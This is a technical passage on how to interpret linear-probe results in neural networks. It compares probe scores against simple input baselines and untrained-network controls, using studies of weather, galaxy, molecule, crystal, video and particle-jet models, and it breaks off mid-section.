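A single number can be a strong baseline. *EarthAlign* (Maani, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to match weather maps with written descriptions. The maps come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and each has 63 variables, such as temperature, wind and humidity, on a 56-by-56 grid. The paper then used linear probes on the frozen transformers to predict the highest sustained wind speed and lowest central pressure of tropical cyclones, as recorded in a separate archive.

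Surface wind and sea-level pressure are among the 63 variables, so Maani and colleagues used the highest wind speed and the lowest pressure on each map as baselines, both uncorrected and corrected by a linear regression. All the test maps come from 2011 to 2013, which are excluded from the training data, so no mid-season storm appears in both the training and test sets.

| Prediction from | R² for wind speed | R² for central pressure |
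|---|---|---|
| Value on the map, uncorrected | 0.108 | 0.520 |
| Value on the map, after linear regression | 0.480 | 0.638 |
| Linear probe, Meteo-CLIP | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Linear probe, Meteo-SigLIP | 0.719 | 0.774 |

Correcting the baseline for wind speed reduces the better probe's gain over it from 0.61 to 0.24. The grid cells are probably too coarse to resolve the strongest winds near a cyclone's centre, so the map's maximum is wrong in a way that a regression can partly correct. For pressure, the probe's gain over the corrected baseline is 0.14. The regression raised the pressure baseline's R² but also increased its average absolute error from 7.61 to 8.43 hectopascals, because least squares reduces a few very large errors even when this makes many small ones larger. The probe's average error was 6.16 hectopascals.

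These baselines are weaker than they could be. Each regression used one number, while the transformers also received the location, the date and 62 other variables. A regression on the lowest pressure, the highest wind, the latitude and their products would have only ten features, and could well score closer to the probes. The probes extract information that the single number doesn't provide, but the comparison can't show how much of it a meteorologist could have obtained from a few more numbers.

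### Galaxies: brightness and distance

The most informative baseline may be a simple property of the data. Cheng, Fouesneau and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra*, trained one transformer on images from the James Webb Space Telescope and another on spectra, and probed both for the total mass of a galaxy's stars. Brighter galaxies tend to have more stars, so one baseline was a linear regression on brightness in the images' single infrared band. Another added the redshift, which indicates distance.

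Every regression used the same 3,452 galaxies, split at random 40 times into equal training and test halves. The researchers also tested the encoders after alignment, an extra training step that makes their outputs similar for an image and a spectrum of the same galaxy. The typical error is in dex, or powers of ten, so 0.30 dex means a factor of two.

| Features | R² | Typical error (dex) |
|---|---|---|
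| Brightness | 0.750 | 0.358 |
| Brightness and redshift | 0.807 | 0.275 |
| Image encoder | 0.780 | 0.376 |
| Spectrum encoder | 0.764 | 0.391 |
| Image encoder, aligned | 0.818 | 0.342 |
| Spectrum encoder, aligned | 0.856 | 0.303 |
| Both encoders | 0.896 | 0.242 |
| Both encoders, aligned | 0.902 | 0.244 |

The image encoder gives an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.75 from brightness alone. Cheng and colleagues note that every learned representation beats the brightness baseline in R². However, the separate encoders have a slightly larger typical error than brightness until they are aligned. The two encoders together score 0.09 higher than brightness and redshift, which is a clear advantage because scores varied by at most about 0.01 between splits.

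Further probes suggest where the scores come from. The image encoder's output predicts brightness with an R² of 0.96 but redshift with only 0.14, while the spectrum encoder's output predicts redshift with 0.84 and brightness with 0.74. Some of the information about brightness came from outside the encoders. Preprocessing removes the overall brightness of each image and spectrum, so Cheng and colleagues added each one's mean and standard deviation to the features that the probes read.

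The image encoder never receives the redshift, so the fair comparison for it is a baseline fitted to brightness alone, not the redshift baseline. For the two encoders together, a quadratic baseline would be a better test than the linear one, because the relation between redshift, brightness and the light a galaxy emits is nonlinear. It would need only three more features: brightness squared, redshift squared, and brightness times redshift.

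## Untrained networks of the same shape

The strength of an input baseline depends on which features the researcher thinks to include. An untrained control applies the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights, so its features come from the architecture rather than from the researcher.

### Why random weights can score well

A layer of random weights computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input. None of them is likely to be the target quantity, but a linear readout can combine hundreds of them to approximate it. The residual stream also helps by keeping the original input available to the readout.

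For example, when a charged particle crosses a magnetic field of strength 1, the sideways force on it is its charge q times its velocity v. Suppose q and v are each 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear regression on q and v scores 0 for the force. We then add one random unit, which computes 0.6q + 0.3v and replaces negative results with 0.

| Charge q | Velocity v | Force qv | Random unit |
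|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A regression on the unit alone scores only 0.17. A regression on the unit, q and v together scores 1, because

qv = (20/3) × unit − 2q − v − 2.

The unit contains the product mixed with q and v, and the readout can subtract q and v because the residual stream still carries them. Any two nonzero weights in place of 0.6 and 0.3 would also allow an exact formula.

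Continuous inputs need more units. If q and v are independent standard normal numbers, then q, v and one random unit give an R² of 0.22 on average. More units of the same kind can raise this to at most 0.88. If each unit also adds a random constant before the cut-off at 0, enough units can bring the score arbitrarily close to 1. A layer with hundreds of units can therefore approximate most simple functions of a few inputs. With hundreds of inputs, there are too many products to cover, so untrained networks do best on quantities that depend fairly simply on the input.

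Other parts of the architecture also contribute. An attention layer with typical initial weights spreads its attention almost evenly, so each token receives roughly the average of the others. Normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, which produces ratios. The activations of a network that passes information between neighbouring atoms depend on how many neighbours an atom has and how far away they are, whatever the weights.

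### Early results from language models

Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes did surprisingly well on randomly initialised language models, and that trained models showed a clear advantage only when the probes had less training data. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) looked for a score that would distinguish trained models from random ones without such adjustments.

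The baseline keeps the trained word embeddings of the language model ELMo and replaces all the weights above them with random matrices. The table compares the first layer above the embeddings in the trained and randomized versions.

| Task | Accuracy: embeddings alone | Accuracy: random layer | Accuracy: trained layer | Code length: random layer (kilobits) | Code length: trained layer (kilobits) |
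|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 294 | 192 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% | 106 | 74 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 1,081 | 570 |

On the first two tasks, the random layer provides about 70% of the trained layer's gain over plain embeddings, presumably because it mixes each word's vector with those of the surrounding words. For predicting the type of phrase, it provides only 16%. The performance of random weights depends heavily on the target, so a researcher can't assume that the control result for one property applies to another.

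The last two columns measure how many bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits a first batch of labels in full. Both sides fit a probe to that batch and use its predictions to shorten the next one, then repeat the process with larger and larger batches. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a long code, even if it ends up accurate. For part of speech, the random layer's code is 53% longer than the trained layer's, although its accuracy is only 2.1 points lower. The accuracy gap also understates the difference, since the random layer's error rate is nearly double the trained layer's, at 4.3% compared with 2.2%.

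### Setting up the control

The researcher first has to decide which parts of the network to reset.

- Keep the tokeniser. It determines what the tokens are, so changing it would change the input as well as the weights.
- Some models have an input encoder that its makers trained separately, such as the network that compresses clips for a video generator. Keeping it tests the training of the transformer alone, while resetting it tests the training of the whole system.
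- Trained embeddings already contain learned information. Voita and Titov kept them, so their control measures only what training added in the layers above. A control for the whole network resets them too.
- Keep the fixed constants that put raw inputs on a common scale, and reset any gains and offsets that the network learned. Batch normalisation layers also store averages from training. These no longer fit once the weights are random, so the researcher has to recompute them by running data through the new network.

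The new weights should come from the model's own initialisation scheme, but that scheme should be checked first, because some diffusion transformers begin training with every block's output multiplied by zero. An untrained copy of such a network passes its embeddings through unchanged, so a probe on any layer is only an input baseline. One remedy is to give these multipliers random values too and report the change.

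Every example has to pass through the same random network. If several machines share the work and each draws its own weights, the probe has to fit a mixture of unrelated representations, and the control's score falls for a reason that has nothing to do with training. Only the weights and the tuned penalty should differ from the pipeline used for the trained network. The whole procedure should be repeated with several weight seeds, because some random networks may score better than others, and repeating it with different data splits doesn't measure that variation.

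Two comparisons are worth reporting. Scoring both networks at the trained network's best layer shows what training changed there. Scoring each network at its own best layer shows whether training improved on the best score the architecture reaches untrained, and this is usually the harder test. An untrained network's scores often change little with depth, and its best layer may be close to the input.

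### A molecule generator and its untrained copy

SynFlowNet designs molecules step by step, applying known chemical reactions to starting materials that laboratories can buy. It is a graph network that represents a molecule as atoms connected by bonds and applies attention within that graph rather than along a sequence. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) probed a version whose training rewarded drug-likeness, a score that combines simple properties such as weight and polarity in a nonlinear formula. They averaged the last layer's activations over the atoms, which gave 256 numbers for each of 32,054 molecules, and fitted linear probes for eleven properties.

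For drug-likeness, the trained network scored 0.586 and an untrained network of the same architecture scored 0.581. Training rewarded drug-likeness directly, so it had seemed the property most likely to improve. The largest gain was 0.036, for flexibility (the number of bonds around which the molecule can twist). The untrained network scored slightly higher on molecular size and weight.

A S and colleagues also trained the probes on shuffled labels, and the scores fell to chance. This shows only that the probes were not memorising.

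Another baseline used no network, only simple counts, such as the number of rings, and a fingerprint, which lists the small groups of atoms in the molecule. It scored 0.612 on drug-likeness, higher than either network. It beat the trained network on four of the eleven properties, by as much as 0.202 for flexibility, and never trailed it by more than 0.036.

The comparison with fingerprints depends on how the data are split. Many of the molecules share a scaffold, the core of rings and the links between them. When A S and colleagues kept molecules with the same scaffold in the same part of the split, the fingerprint baseline for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568, while the trained network's score hardly changed and was now 0.019 ahead. They advise against interpreting this lead as learned chemistry, because the architecture alone may cope better with new scaffolds than fingerprints do.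 They ran the untrained control only on the random split, so that possibility remains untested.

They also used only one random initialisation, and the spread they report for the untrained drug-likeness score (0.016) comes from varying the data split. Another initialisation could easily reverse a difference of 0.005, but is unlikely to reveal a large effect of training.

The trained weights no longer exist, and A S and colleagues worked from saved activations. They could still run the untrained-network control, one of the easiest checks on a probe, because it needs only the architecture and the molecules.

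### Crystals: large gains for some properties

Training made a much bigger difference in ORB-v3 and UMA-S, two networks that predict the energy of a crystal and the forces on its atoms. Both are graph networks, which pass information between neighbouring atoms. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable and ordered*, probed them for nine properties of 154,875 crystals from the Materials Project database. The main scores come from gradient-boosted trees, which are much more flexible than a linear probe.

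Stepurko and Laulainen reset every parameter for the control, using one seed. They also fitted the same trees to a composition baseline, which consists of 132 statistics about the elements in each crystal's formula. The table shows five of the nine properties. A crystal's energy above hull is the energy it could release by breaking up into more stable materials, and its band gap determines whether it conducts electricity. The crystal system is one of seven symmetry classes, and its score is the macro-F1, which is the average of the classes' F1 scores. A perfect score is 1.

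| Property | Composition | ORB-v3: trained | ORB-v3: random, same layer | ORB-v3: random, best layer | UMA-S: trained | UMA-S: random, same layer | UMA-S: random, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Band gap | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Density | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
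| Magnetic-moment density | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Crystal system (F1) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

At the trained network's best layer, training raised R² by 0.38 to 0.41 for energy above hull and by 0.27 to 0.30 for band gap. The gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.06 across density, magnetic-moment density and bulk modulus (a measure of stiffness), with density gaining 0.03 to 0.04.

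The gain for density looks small partly because of the R² scale. In ORB-v3, training raises R² for density from 0.952 to 0.982, which reduces the typical error by 39%. For band gap, training raises R² from 0.618 to 0.890, which reduces the typical error by 46%. These percentage reductions are similar, even though the gain in R² is nine times larger for band gap.

When each network is scored at its own best layer, the trained networks' gain for energy above hull shrinks to between 0.26 and 0.29. For the crystal system, the random ORB-v3 network scores 0.68 and the trained one 0.62. Comparing them only at the same layer would have shown the trained network ahead by 0.19.

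The random networks beat the composition baseline by a wide margin on energy above hull, probably because crystals with the same formula can have different structures, which the composition baseline ignores. They do worse than the composition baseline on band gap. That baseline's statistics include chemical information about each element, which a random network lacks. The trained network's band-gap score is about 0.3 higher than the random networks' and about 0.2 higher than the composition baseline's.

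For band gap, the trained networks' advantage grew with depth, while the random networks' scores stayed nearly flat. Voita and Titov found the same flat pattern across ELMo's random layers. Scores that rise with depth only in the trained network are better evidence of learning than a high score at any single layer. However, the comparison with random weights used boosted trees, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would appear with a linear probe.

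### A symmetry score that depended on orientation

UMA-S would have scored higher on crystal systems if Stepurko and Laulainen had used all of its activations. Some of these activations rotate with the crystal, like the components of a velocity. With them included, the trees reached an F1 of 0.902 on 1,000 test crystals, but the score fell to 0.408 when Stepurko and Laulainen rotated each crystal randomly. Rotating a crystal doesn't change its symmetry, so the trees must have relied on the orientation in which the database stores each structure.

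The random network's score also fell after rotation, from 0.85 to 0.32, which shows that the shortcut came from the data and the architecture and didn't require training. Stepurko and Laulainen therefore based their reported score on features that don't change under rotation. With these features, rotation lowered the trained network's score from 0.834 to 0.813 and the random network's from 0.66 to 0.65.

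Before rotation, the random network with all its activations scored higher than the trained network with only its rotation-invariant features. When an untrained network does this well on a property that ought to be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut. A similar shortcut may explain why the random ORB-v3 network beat the trained one. Its best score came from bond features at the very start of the network, which it computes from bond lengths and directions, and the directions depend on orientation. This explanation is a guess, because Stepurko and Laulainen repeated the rotation test with random weights only for UMA-S.

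### Video: how much the readout matters

*RigidBench* made a random copy of the video generator Wan 2.2 by resetting the transformer to random weights and keeping the separately trained network that compresses each clip. It fitted probes on the original model, the random copy and a version fine-tuned on simulated videos, to predict each object's position and whether the object was touching anything. The contact score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random moment with contact above a random moment without it, so guessing gives 0.5. All scores are averaged over 30 transformer blocks and five noise levels.

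| Transformer | Position, linear (R²) | Position, MLP (R²) | Contact, linear (AUC) | Contact, MLP (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Wan 2.2, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

On position, Wan scores 0.32 higher than its random copy with a linear probe and 0.11 higher with an MLP. *RigidBench* explains that the compressed clip and the arrangement of its tokens already contain spatial information, which a nonlinear probe can extract without a trained transformer. The effect of training therefore shows most clearly with the linear probe. A regression on the compressed clip itself, averaged over the same tokens, would show how much of the random copy's 0.39 was present before the transformer processed the clip.

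The averages also hide some variation. At one of the five noise levels, the random copy came close to the trained networks on position.

Part of the linear gap may come from how *RigidBench* fitted the probes, training each for 20 passes through the data at a single learning rate. If the random network's activations have a different scale, its probes may have been further from their best fit when training stopped. Some fits clearly went wrong, since the linear probes for velocity on the original Wan averaged an R² of about −15, far below what a well-fitted probe would score even if the activations contained no information about velocity. An exact ridge solution would remove this doubt if the penalty were tuned for each network, because a fixed penalty can also favour one network over another.

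### Machine faults: a tie at a low score

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests whether language models can interpret sensor recordings from industrial robots, including 27 kinds of deliberately introduced fault. Linear probes on the activations of one open-weight model detected the presence of a fault with a score of 0.83, even where the model's own answers were worse than chance. Probes could decode the type of fault only weakly, and no better than from an untrained network. *FactoryBench* concludes that the model fails to report faults that can be decoded from its activations, and that it lacks a representation of the fault type.

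The second conclusion is stronger because both networks scored well below 1, which left plenty of room for training to help. The recordings also probably contain enough information to identify the fault type, since a robotics expert with analysis software scored 0.98 on a set of questions that included identifying faults. But the networks tied only on a linear readout, and the model might encode the fault type nonlinearly. For the presence of a fault, the untrained score is again a better reference than chance, because a collision produces a sudden spike in force that random layers can easily pass on to a probe.

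### What a tie does and does not imply

When a probe scores the same on a trained network and its untrained copy, the score is no evidence of learning, but training may still have changed the network. SynFlowNet generates drug-like molecules that chemists could make, and A S and colleagues point out that its untrained copy can't. Training must have changed how the network chooses its next step, which none of their probes tested.

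A tie between the trained and untrained networks' probe scores also doesn't mean that the trained network ignores the quantity. If the architecture makes molecular weight easy for a probe to read before training, later layers can learn to use it without making it any easier to read.

The two networks may also differ in how many examples a probe needs to learn the quantity. Suppose a linear probe can predict it with an R² of 0.9 from the 10 largest principal components of the trained network's activations, but needs 200 components for the untrained one. With 20,000 examples, least squares on those components scores about 0.90 for both networks. With 300 examples, it scores 0.90 for the trained network and about 0.70 for the untrained one, because the untrained network's probe has 20 times as many weights to estimate. Voita and Titov's code length detects this kind of difference. If the two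 networks tie on a large dataset, the comparison is therefore worth repeating on smaller training sets.

A tie between the trained and untrained networks is also weaker evidence about training when both scores are near the maximum. Probes on SynFlowNet predict molecular size with an R² of 0.996, so training could hardly have improved on the untrained network. Probing for a property like this can't show whether the network learned any chemistry. A researcher could have known that before fitting any probes, because size is close to a weighted count of the atoms.

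A gap between the trained and untrained networks also needs careful interpretation. An untrained network can score badly because its random layers obscure information that was easy to read from the input, as may have happened with band gap. The trained network's gain over random weights is then larger than its gain over a simple baseline, and only the smaller gain is safe to report as an advantage over what was already available. Even a real gain may come from the network having learned a related quantity. ORB-v3 and UMA-S learned to predict energies, and energy above hull is calculated from energies, so much of the improvement in a probe for energy above hull may come from what the networks learned about energies.

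## Separating a quantity from its correlates: a particle-jet classifier

When two quantities vary together, a probe for one can succeed by reading the other. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes can pick up activations that merely correlate with their target. In the jet classifier that Rai and Ganguly studied, one target, D₂, describes how a jet's energy clusters, and the jet's mass alone explains 59% of the variance in D₂. A probe for D₂ could therefore score about 0.59 on activations that encoded only the mass.

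### Subtracting a known correlate

To residualise a target, a researcher subtracts the part that the correlate predicts and probes for what remains. For D₂ and the mass m, the steps are:

1. On the training jets, fit a regression that predicts D₂ from m. Rai and Ganguly used a cubic, a + bm + cm² + dm³.
2. Subtract its predictions from D₂ in the training and test jets, using the same four coefficients for both.
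3. Fit the probe to the remainders of the training jets.
4. Score it on the remainders of the test jets. Their variance is now the denominator of R².

With cross-validation, all four steps must be repeated within each fold. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, a brain-imaging study, points out that a correction fitted to the whole dataset leaks information from the test examples. The leakage is negligible when four coefficients are fitted to thousands of jets, but it can be large when a correction for dozens of correlates is fitted to a hundred examples.

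The score on the remainders is a share of a smaller variance. To express it as a share of the target's total variance, multiply:

(1 − R² of the correlate alone) × R² on the remainders.

A polynomial correction removes only the dependence that a polynomial can fit. Suppose masses are spread evenly from 0 to 300 GeV, and the target is 1 for jets between 150 and 200 GeV and 0 otherwise. Mass determines this target completely, yet the best cubic explains only 29% of its variance. The other 71% stays in the remainder, and a probe can predict it if some direction in the activations responds to that range of masses. A top-quark classifier may well have such a direction, because top quarks have a mass of about 173 GeV. If the correction has worked, a flexible method such as decision trees should fail to predict the remainders from mass. Researchers can also fit and score the probe on jets within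 a narrow range of masses, which requires no assumption about the shape of the dependence.

Some studies correct the activations instead of the target, as Steier did for molecules. This leaves traces that a nonlinear probe can exploit, and it can even create them. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) shuffled the features of a dataset and used linear regression to "remove" the correct answers from them. A decision tree could then recover the answers almost perfectly.

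When several measurements are correlated, subtracting them in order can make a network's activations easier to interpret. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2025) compared jet measurements with the principal components of a network's activations. The first component mostly tracked the number of particles. Wide jets tend to have more particles, so they subtracted the part of the width that was linear in the particle count, and the remainder matched the second component. They then subtracted both from other measurements that were candidates for the third component. Principal components are uncorrelated, so a measurement that mixes count and width can't match any single one well.

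Residualising can also remove too much. Top jets are heavier than ordinary jets and have a different internal structure, and both differences come from the same decay. Subtracting mass removes some information about that structure, so a low score on the remainders doesn't show that the network fails to encode the quantity.

### Measuring the inside of a jet

A top quark decays almost immediately into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W often decays into two lighter quarks. If the top quark is moving fast enough, the sprays of particles from all three quarks merge into one jet with three cores, or *prongs*, where an ordinary jet usually has one. Larkoski (2024) lists the minimum requirements for identifying a jet as a top quark: three energetic subjets, one of them from a bottom quark; a total mass consistent with a top quark; and a pair of subjets whose combined mass is consistent with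 a W.

The *jet mass* is the mass of a single particle with the jet's total energy and momentum. For a narrow jet with momentum p,

m² ≈ p² Σ zᵢθᵢ²,

where zᵢ is particle i's share of the momentum and θᵢ its angular distance from the jet's axis. Two particles that share 600 GeV equally, each 0.3 from the axis, have a mass of about 180 GeV. The squared mass is also a sum over pairs of particles, but *Energy flow polynomials* shows that the pair sum reduces to this sum with one term per particle.

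*N-subjettiness*, τ_N, measures how closely a jet's particles cluster around N axes. Each particle contributes its momentum times its distance to the nearest axis, and the axes are placed to minimize the total. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) describes τ_N as the work needed to move the jet's energy onto N points. The ratio τ₃₂ = τ₃/τ₂ is low when three axes fit much better than two, which makes it a standard variable for identifying top quarks. Similarly, τ₂₁ is low for jets with two prongs.

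*Energy correlators* need no axes. They add up products of momentum shares and distances over all pairs or triples of particles:

e₂ = Σ zᵢzⱼθᵢⱼ and e₃ = Σ zᵢzⱼzₖθᵢⱼθᵢₖθⱼₖ.

In a jet with two narrow prongs, any three particles include two from the same prong, so at least one of their three pairwise distances is small, which makes e₃ small. The ratios C₂ = e₃/e₂² and D₂ = e₃/e₂³ are therefore low for jets with two prongs. C₃ and N₃ extend the idea to groups of four particles to identify jets with three prongs.

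### The classifier and its layer profile

Rai and Ganguly trained a small Particle Transformer with 1.3 million parameters on 200,000 simulated jets, half of them from top quarks. The model has four layers in which particles attend to one another, each with four attention heads, and two more layers that combine their output into one vector. Its AUC is 0.979.

They averaged the activations over the particles and fitted ridge probes with a fixed penalty of 1, using 7,000 jets for training and 3,000 for testing. A probe with 128 weights would explain less than 2% of the training variance by chance, so memorisation is not a concern. The mass probe scored 0.881 at the embedding, before any attention, and 0.974 after one layer. The high score at the embedding makes sense because the embedding network processes each particle separately and the probe averages the results, which is nearly all that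 the formula for m² requires. The score for τ₃₂ rose slowly, from 0.342 at the embedding to 0.660 after the fourth layer.

For the comparison between energy correlators and N-subjettiness, they used a smaller set of 5,000 jets.

| Quantity | Prongs targeted | Embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | Best layer | Rise from embedding to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | – | 0.862 | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.110 |
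| C₂ | 2 | 0.670 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.275 |
| D₂ | 2 | 0.639 | 0.839 | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.206 |
| τ₂₁ | 2 | 0.189 | 0.597 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.483 |
| N₃ | 3 | 0.374 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.430 |
| C₃ | 3 | 0.303 | 0.648 | 0.623 | 0.672 | 0.369 |
| τ₃₂ | 3 | 0.310 | 0.465 | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.271 |

Rai and Ganguly conclude from these scores that the network favours energy correlators over N-subjettiness, and two-prong structure over three-prong structure. They suggest that the network has reduced finding a top quark to the easier task of finding the W boson inside it.

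Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between samples. D₂ leads N₃ by only 0.041 in this table, while its best score differed by 0.058 between this sample (0.845) and the larger one (0.903). Overfitting could account for only about 0.01 of that difference. A few jets with extreme values are a more likely cause, because D₂ is a ratio with a cubed denominator. C₂'s lead of 0.141 over N₃ is more convincing.

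### What remains after removing the mass

Rai and Ganguly residualised D₂ and τ₃₂ against mass in the larger sample, fitting the cubic on the training jets only. The last two rows of the table give their scores as shares of the total variance.

| | D₂ | τ₃₂ |
|---|---|---|
| R² from mass alone | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Probe at the embedding | 0.741 | 0.342 |
| Probe at the embedding, mass removed | 0.368 | 0.141 |
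| Probe at the best layer | 0.903 | 0.660 |
| Probe at the best layer, mass removed | 0.807 | 0.531 |
| Mass-free share of total variance, embedding | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mass-free share of total variance, best layer | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Mass could account for about four-fifths of the D₂ score at the embedding (0.59 of 0.741). Later layers clearly add information about D₂ that mass doesn't provide.

D₂'s lead over τ₃₂ grows from 0.243 to 0.276 after the correction, and Rai and Ganguly conclude that mass did not cause the lead. That is reasonable, since a probe that could read only mass would have scored about zero on both remainders, apart from whatever the cubic fit missed. However, the wider gap is not evidence of a stronger preference for D₂, because the probe recovers more mass-free information about τ₃₂ than about D₂ as a share of total variance. D₂ scores higher on the remainders partly because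 less of its variance remains after the correction.

The control also can't support either of the two broader claims, because D₂ is a two-prong energy correlator and τ₃₂ is a three-prong N-subjettiness ratio, so they differ in both type and number of prongs. Comparing N₃ with τ₃₂ would test the preference for correlators, and comparing C₂ with N₃ would test the preference for two prongs, but Rai and Ganguly did not residualise N₃ or C₂.

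Another likely correlate is the jet's label, top or ordinary. A linear classifier fitted to the same averaged activations separates the two kinds of jet with an AUC of 0.918 at the embedding and 0.971 after one layer. If D₂ or τ₃₂ differs on average between them, part of a probe's score can come from telling them apart. Fitting and scoring the probes separately on each kind of jet would prevent this.

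### Whether a higher score means a preference

The two-prong correlators C₂ and D₂ already score higher than the three-prong N₃ at the embedding, before any information has passed between particles. Much of the ordering therefore comes from how easily an average over single particles can approximate each quantity. The attention layers narrow the gap. When each quantity is probed at its best layer instead of the embedding, the lead over N₃ falls from 0.296 to 0.141 for C₂ and from 0.265 to 0.041 for D₂. This isn't evidence of a bias toward three prongs either, because quantities that start with a high score have less room to rise.

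Ratios are a particular problem for linear probes. Suppose the activations hold τ₂ and τ₃ exactly, and τ₃₂ is independent of τ₂. The best linear probe for τ₃₂ then scores

R² = 1/(1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of τ₂ divided by its mean. If c is 0.5, the score is 0.8, and if c is 1, it is 0.5, although the activations determine the ratio completely.

Probes of other networks also score lower on the ratio τ₃₂ than on τ₂ or τ₃. *Interpretability Study on Deep Learning for Jet Physics* (Cheng, 2019) reports probe scores of 0.62 for τ₂, 0.53 for τ₃ and 0.39 for τ₃₂ in a recursive network trained to identify top quarks. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) covers five transformers trained on the same task. At the last layer, scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 for τ₂, from 0.77 to 0.89 for τ₃ and from 0.57 to 0.63 for τ₃₂. We can therefore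 learn little about any one network from a low score for τ₃₂.

The target may also be harder to predict on ordinary jets. In *Energy flow polynomials*, linear regression on sums over particles predicted τ₃₂ well for top jets but poorly for jets with fewer prongs. Half the jets in Rai and Ganguly's data are ordinary.

The network's design may also favour energy correlators. The four features it receives for each pair of particles bias every attention head, and the correlators are built from the same distances and momenta. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge this match but still say the network discovered the correlator-like representation, since nothing in the training labels refers to it. However, the input already supplies many of the quantities needed to compute the correlators. One of the five transformers that Agarwal and colleagues probed has no pair features, and it scored 0.625 on τ₃₂, about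 the same as a Particle Transformer at 0.610. They didn't probe for D₂ or C₂. If those also scored equally well without pair features, the features would be unlikely to explain the correlators' lead.

A high score also doesn't mean that a quantity matters more for the task. The five transformers have almost identical AUCs, between 0.9856 and 0.9869, but their probe scores for the number of particles range from 0.83 to 0.97. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that linear decodability reflects how a network organises its representation and doesn't directly measure usefulness. In *Do Jet Taggers Learn Physics?*, Tiourine and Thais (2026) give more direct evidence of use. They took jets from Higgs bosons that decay to charm quarks and shifted a transformer's activations along a direction for particle count. The predictions moved towards Higgs bosons that decay to gluons.

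It is plausible that the network detects the W boson, and some of its attention heads do attend to pairs of particles with a large combined mass. But in four of the six heads that Rai and Ganguly identify as most important, attention distinguishes top jets from ordinary ones better on a three-particle measure than on a two-particle one. They explain that three-prong information determines where the heads attend, but that the heads pass on mostly two-prong information. That could be true, but it makes the W hypothesis compatible with either result. Since a top jet normally contains a W, a good representation of the whole decay would also include two-prong structure. A more direct test would be to probe for the W's momentum, which the simulation can supply, and then remove the direction the probe finds from the activations.

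### The baselines these probes lack

Rai and Ganguly do not compare their probes with an untrained network or a regression on the input. Their only random baseline is for attention heads, so it does not help interpret the probe scores. With all but the six important heads switched off, the network still has an AUC of 0.953, and 8 of 200 random sets of six heads do at least as well.

An input baseline could start with the number of particles and the averages of zθ and zθ² over them, then add some of the sums over pairs and triples described earlier. If a regression on these features also predicted C₂ better than it predicted N₃, the ordering would not be evidence of what the network had learned. The embedding scores are only a partial substitute for this baseline, because the embedding is itself a trained network.

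An untrained copy of the transformer would keep the pair features but randomise the weights that process them. If probes of this copy also scored higher on correlators than on N-subjettiness, the difference would come from the architecture and the targets. If the difference appeared only after training, it would support Rai and Ganguly's interpretation. Agarwal and colleagues report no untrained control either, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

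Repeating the probes on other trained networks would also help. Rai and Ganguly trained five networks from different random seeds but probed only one, and gave no intervals for the scores. Agarwal and colleagues combined three seeds with resampled jets, and the 95% interval for the τ₂₁ score in one of their transformers ran from 0.45 to 0.56.

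## Measuring the extra linear access

A network can make a quantity easier to extract from its input but cannot add information about it. This limit follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* applied to the language model BERT. If BERT never gives two sentences the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, so researchers using a perfect probe would learn about language but nothing about BERT.

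In theory, BERT's activations are at least as informative about a word's part of speech as a fixed vector for that word. But the measured gain was zero or negative in six of the eleven languages tested, because the probes had to learn from limited data.

The theorem also ignores how hard the information is to extract. To take account of this, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much some data improve the predictions of a restricted class of predictors. Unlike ordinary information, this usable information can increase through computation. For linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed size, it equals

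R² × Var(y),

where R² is the best score that a linear regression can reach and Var(y) is the variance of the target. *Extra linear access* therefore means that a linear regression predicts the quantity better from the activations than from some baseline.

A claim of extra linear access is meaningful only relative to a specified baseline, because no probe can score higher than a baseline that computes the quantity exactly, as the cubic baseline does for the oscillator's energy.

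### Difference and share of the gap

The simplest measure is the probe's score minus the baseline's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses it for classification probes, taking the better of two baselines: always guessing the most common class, and a classifier that uses only the words of the question.

Another measure is the share of the remaining gap that the probe closes:

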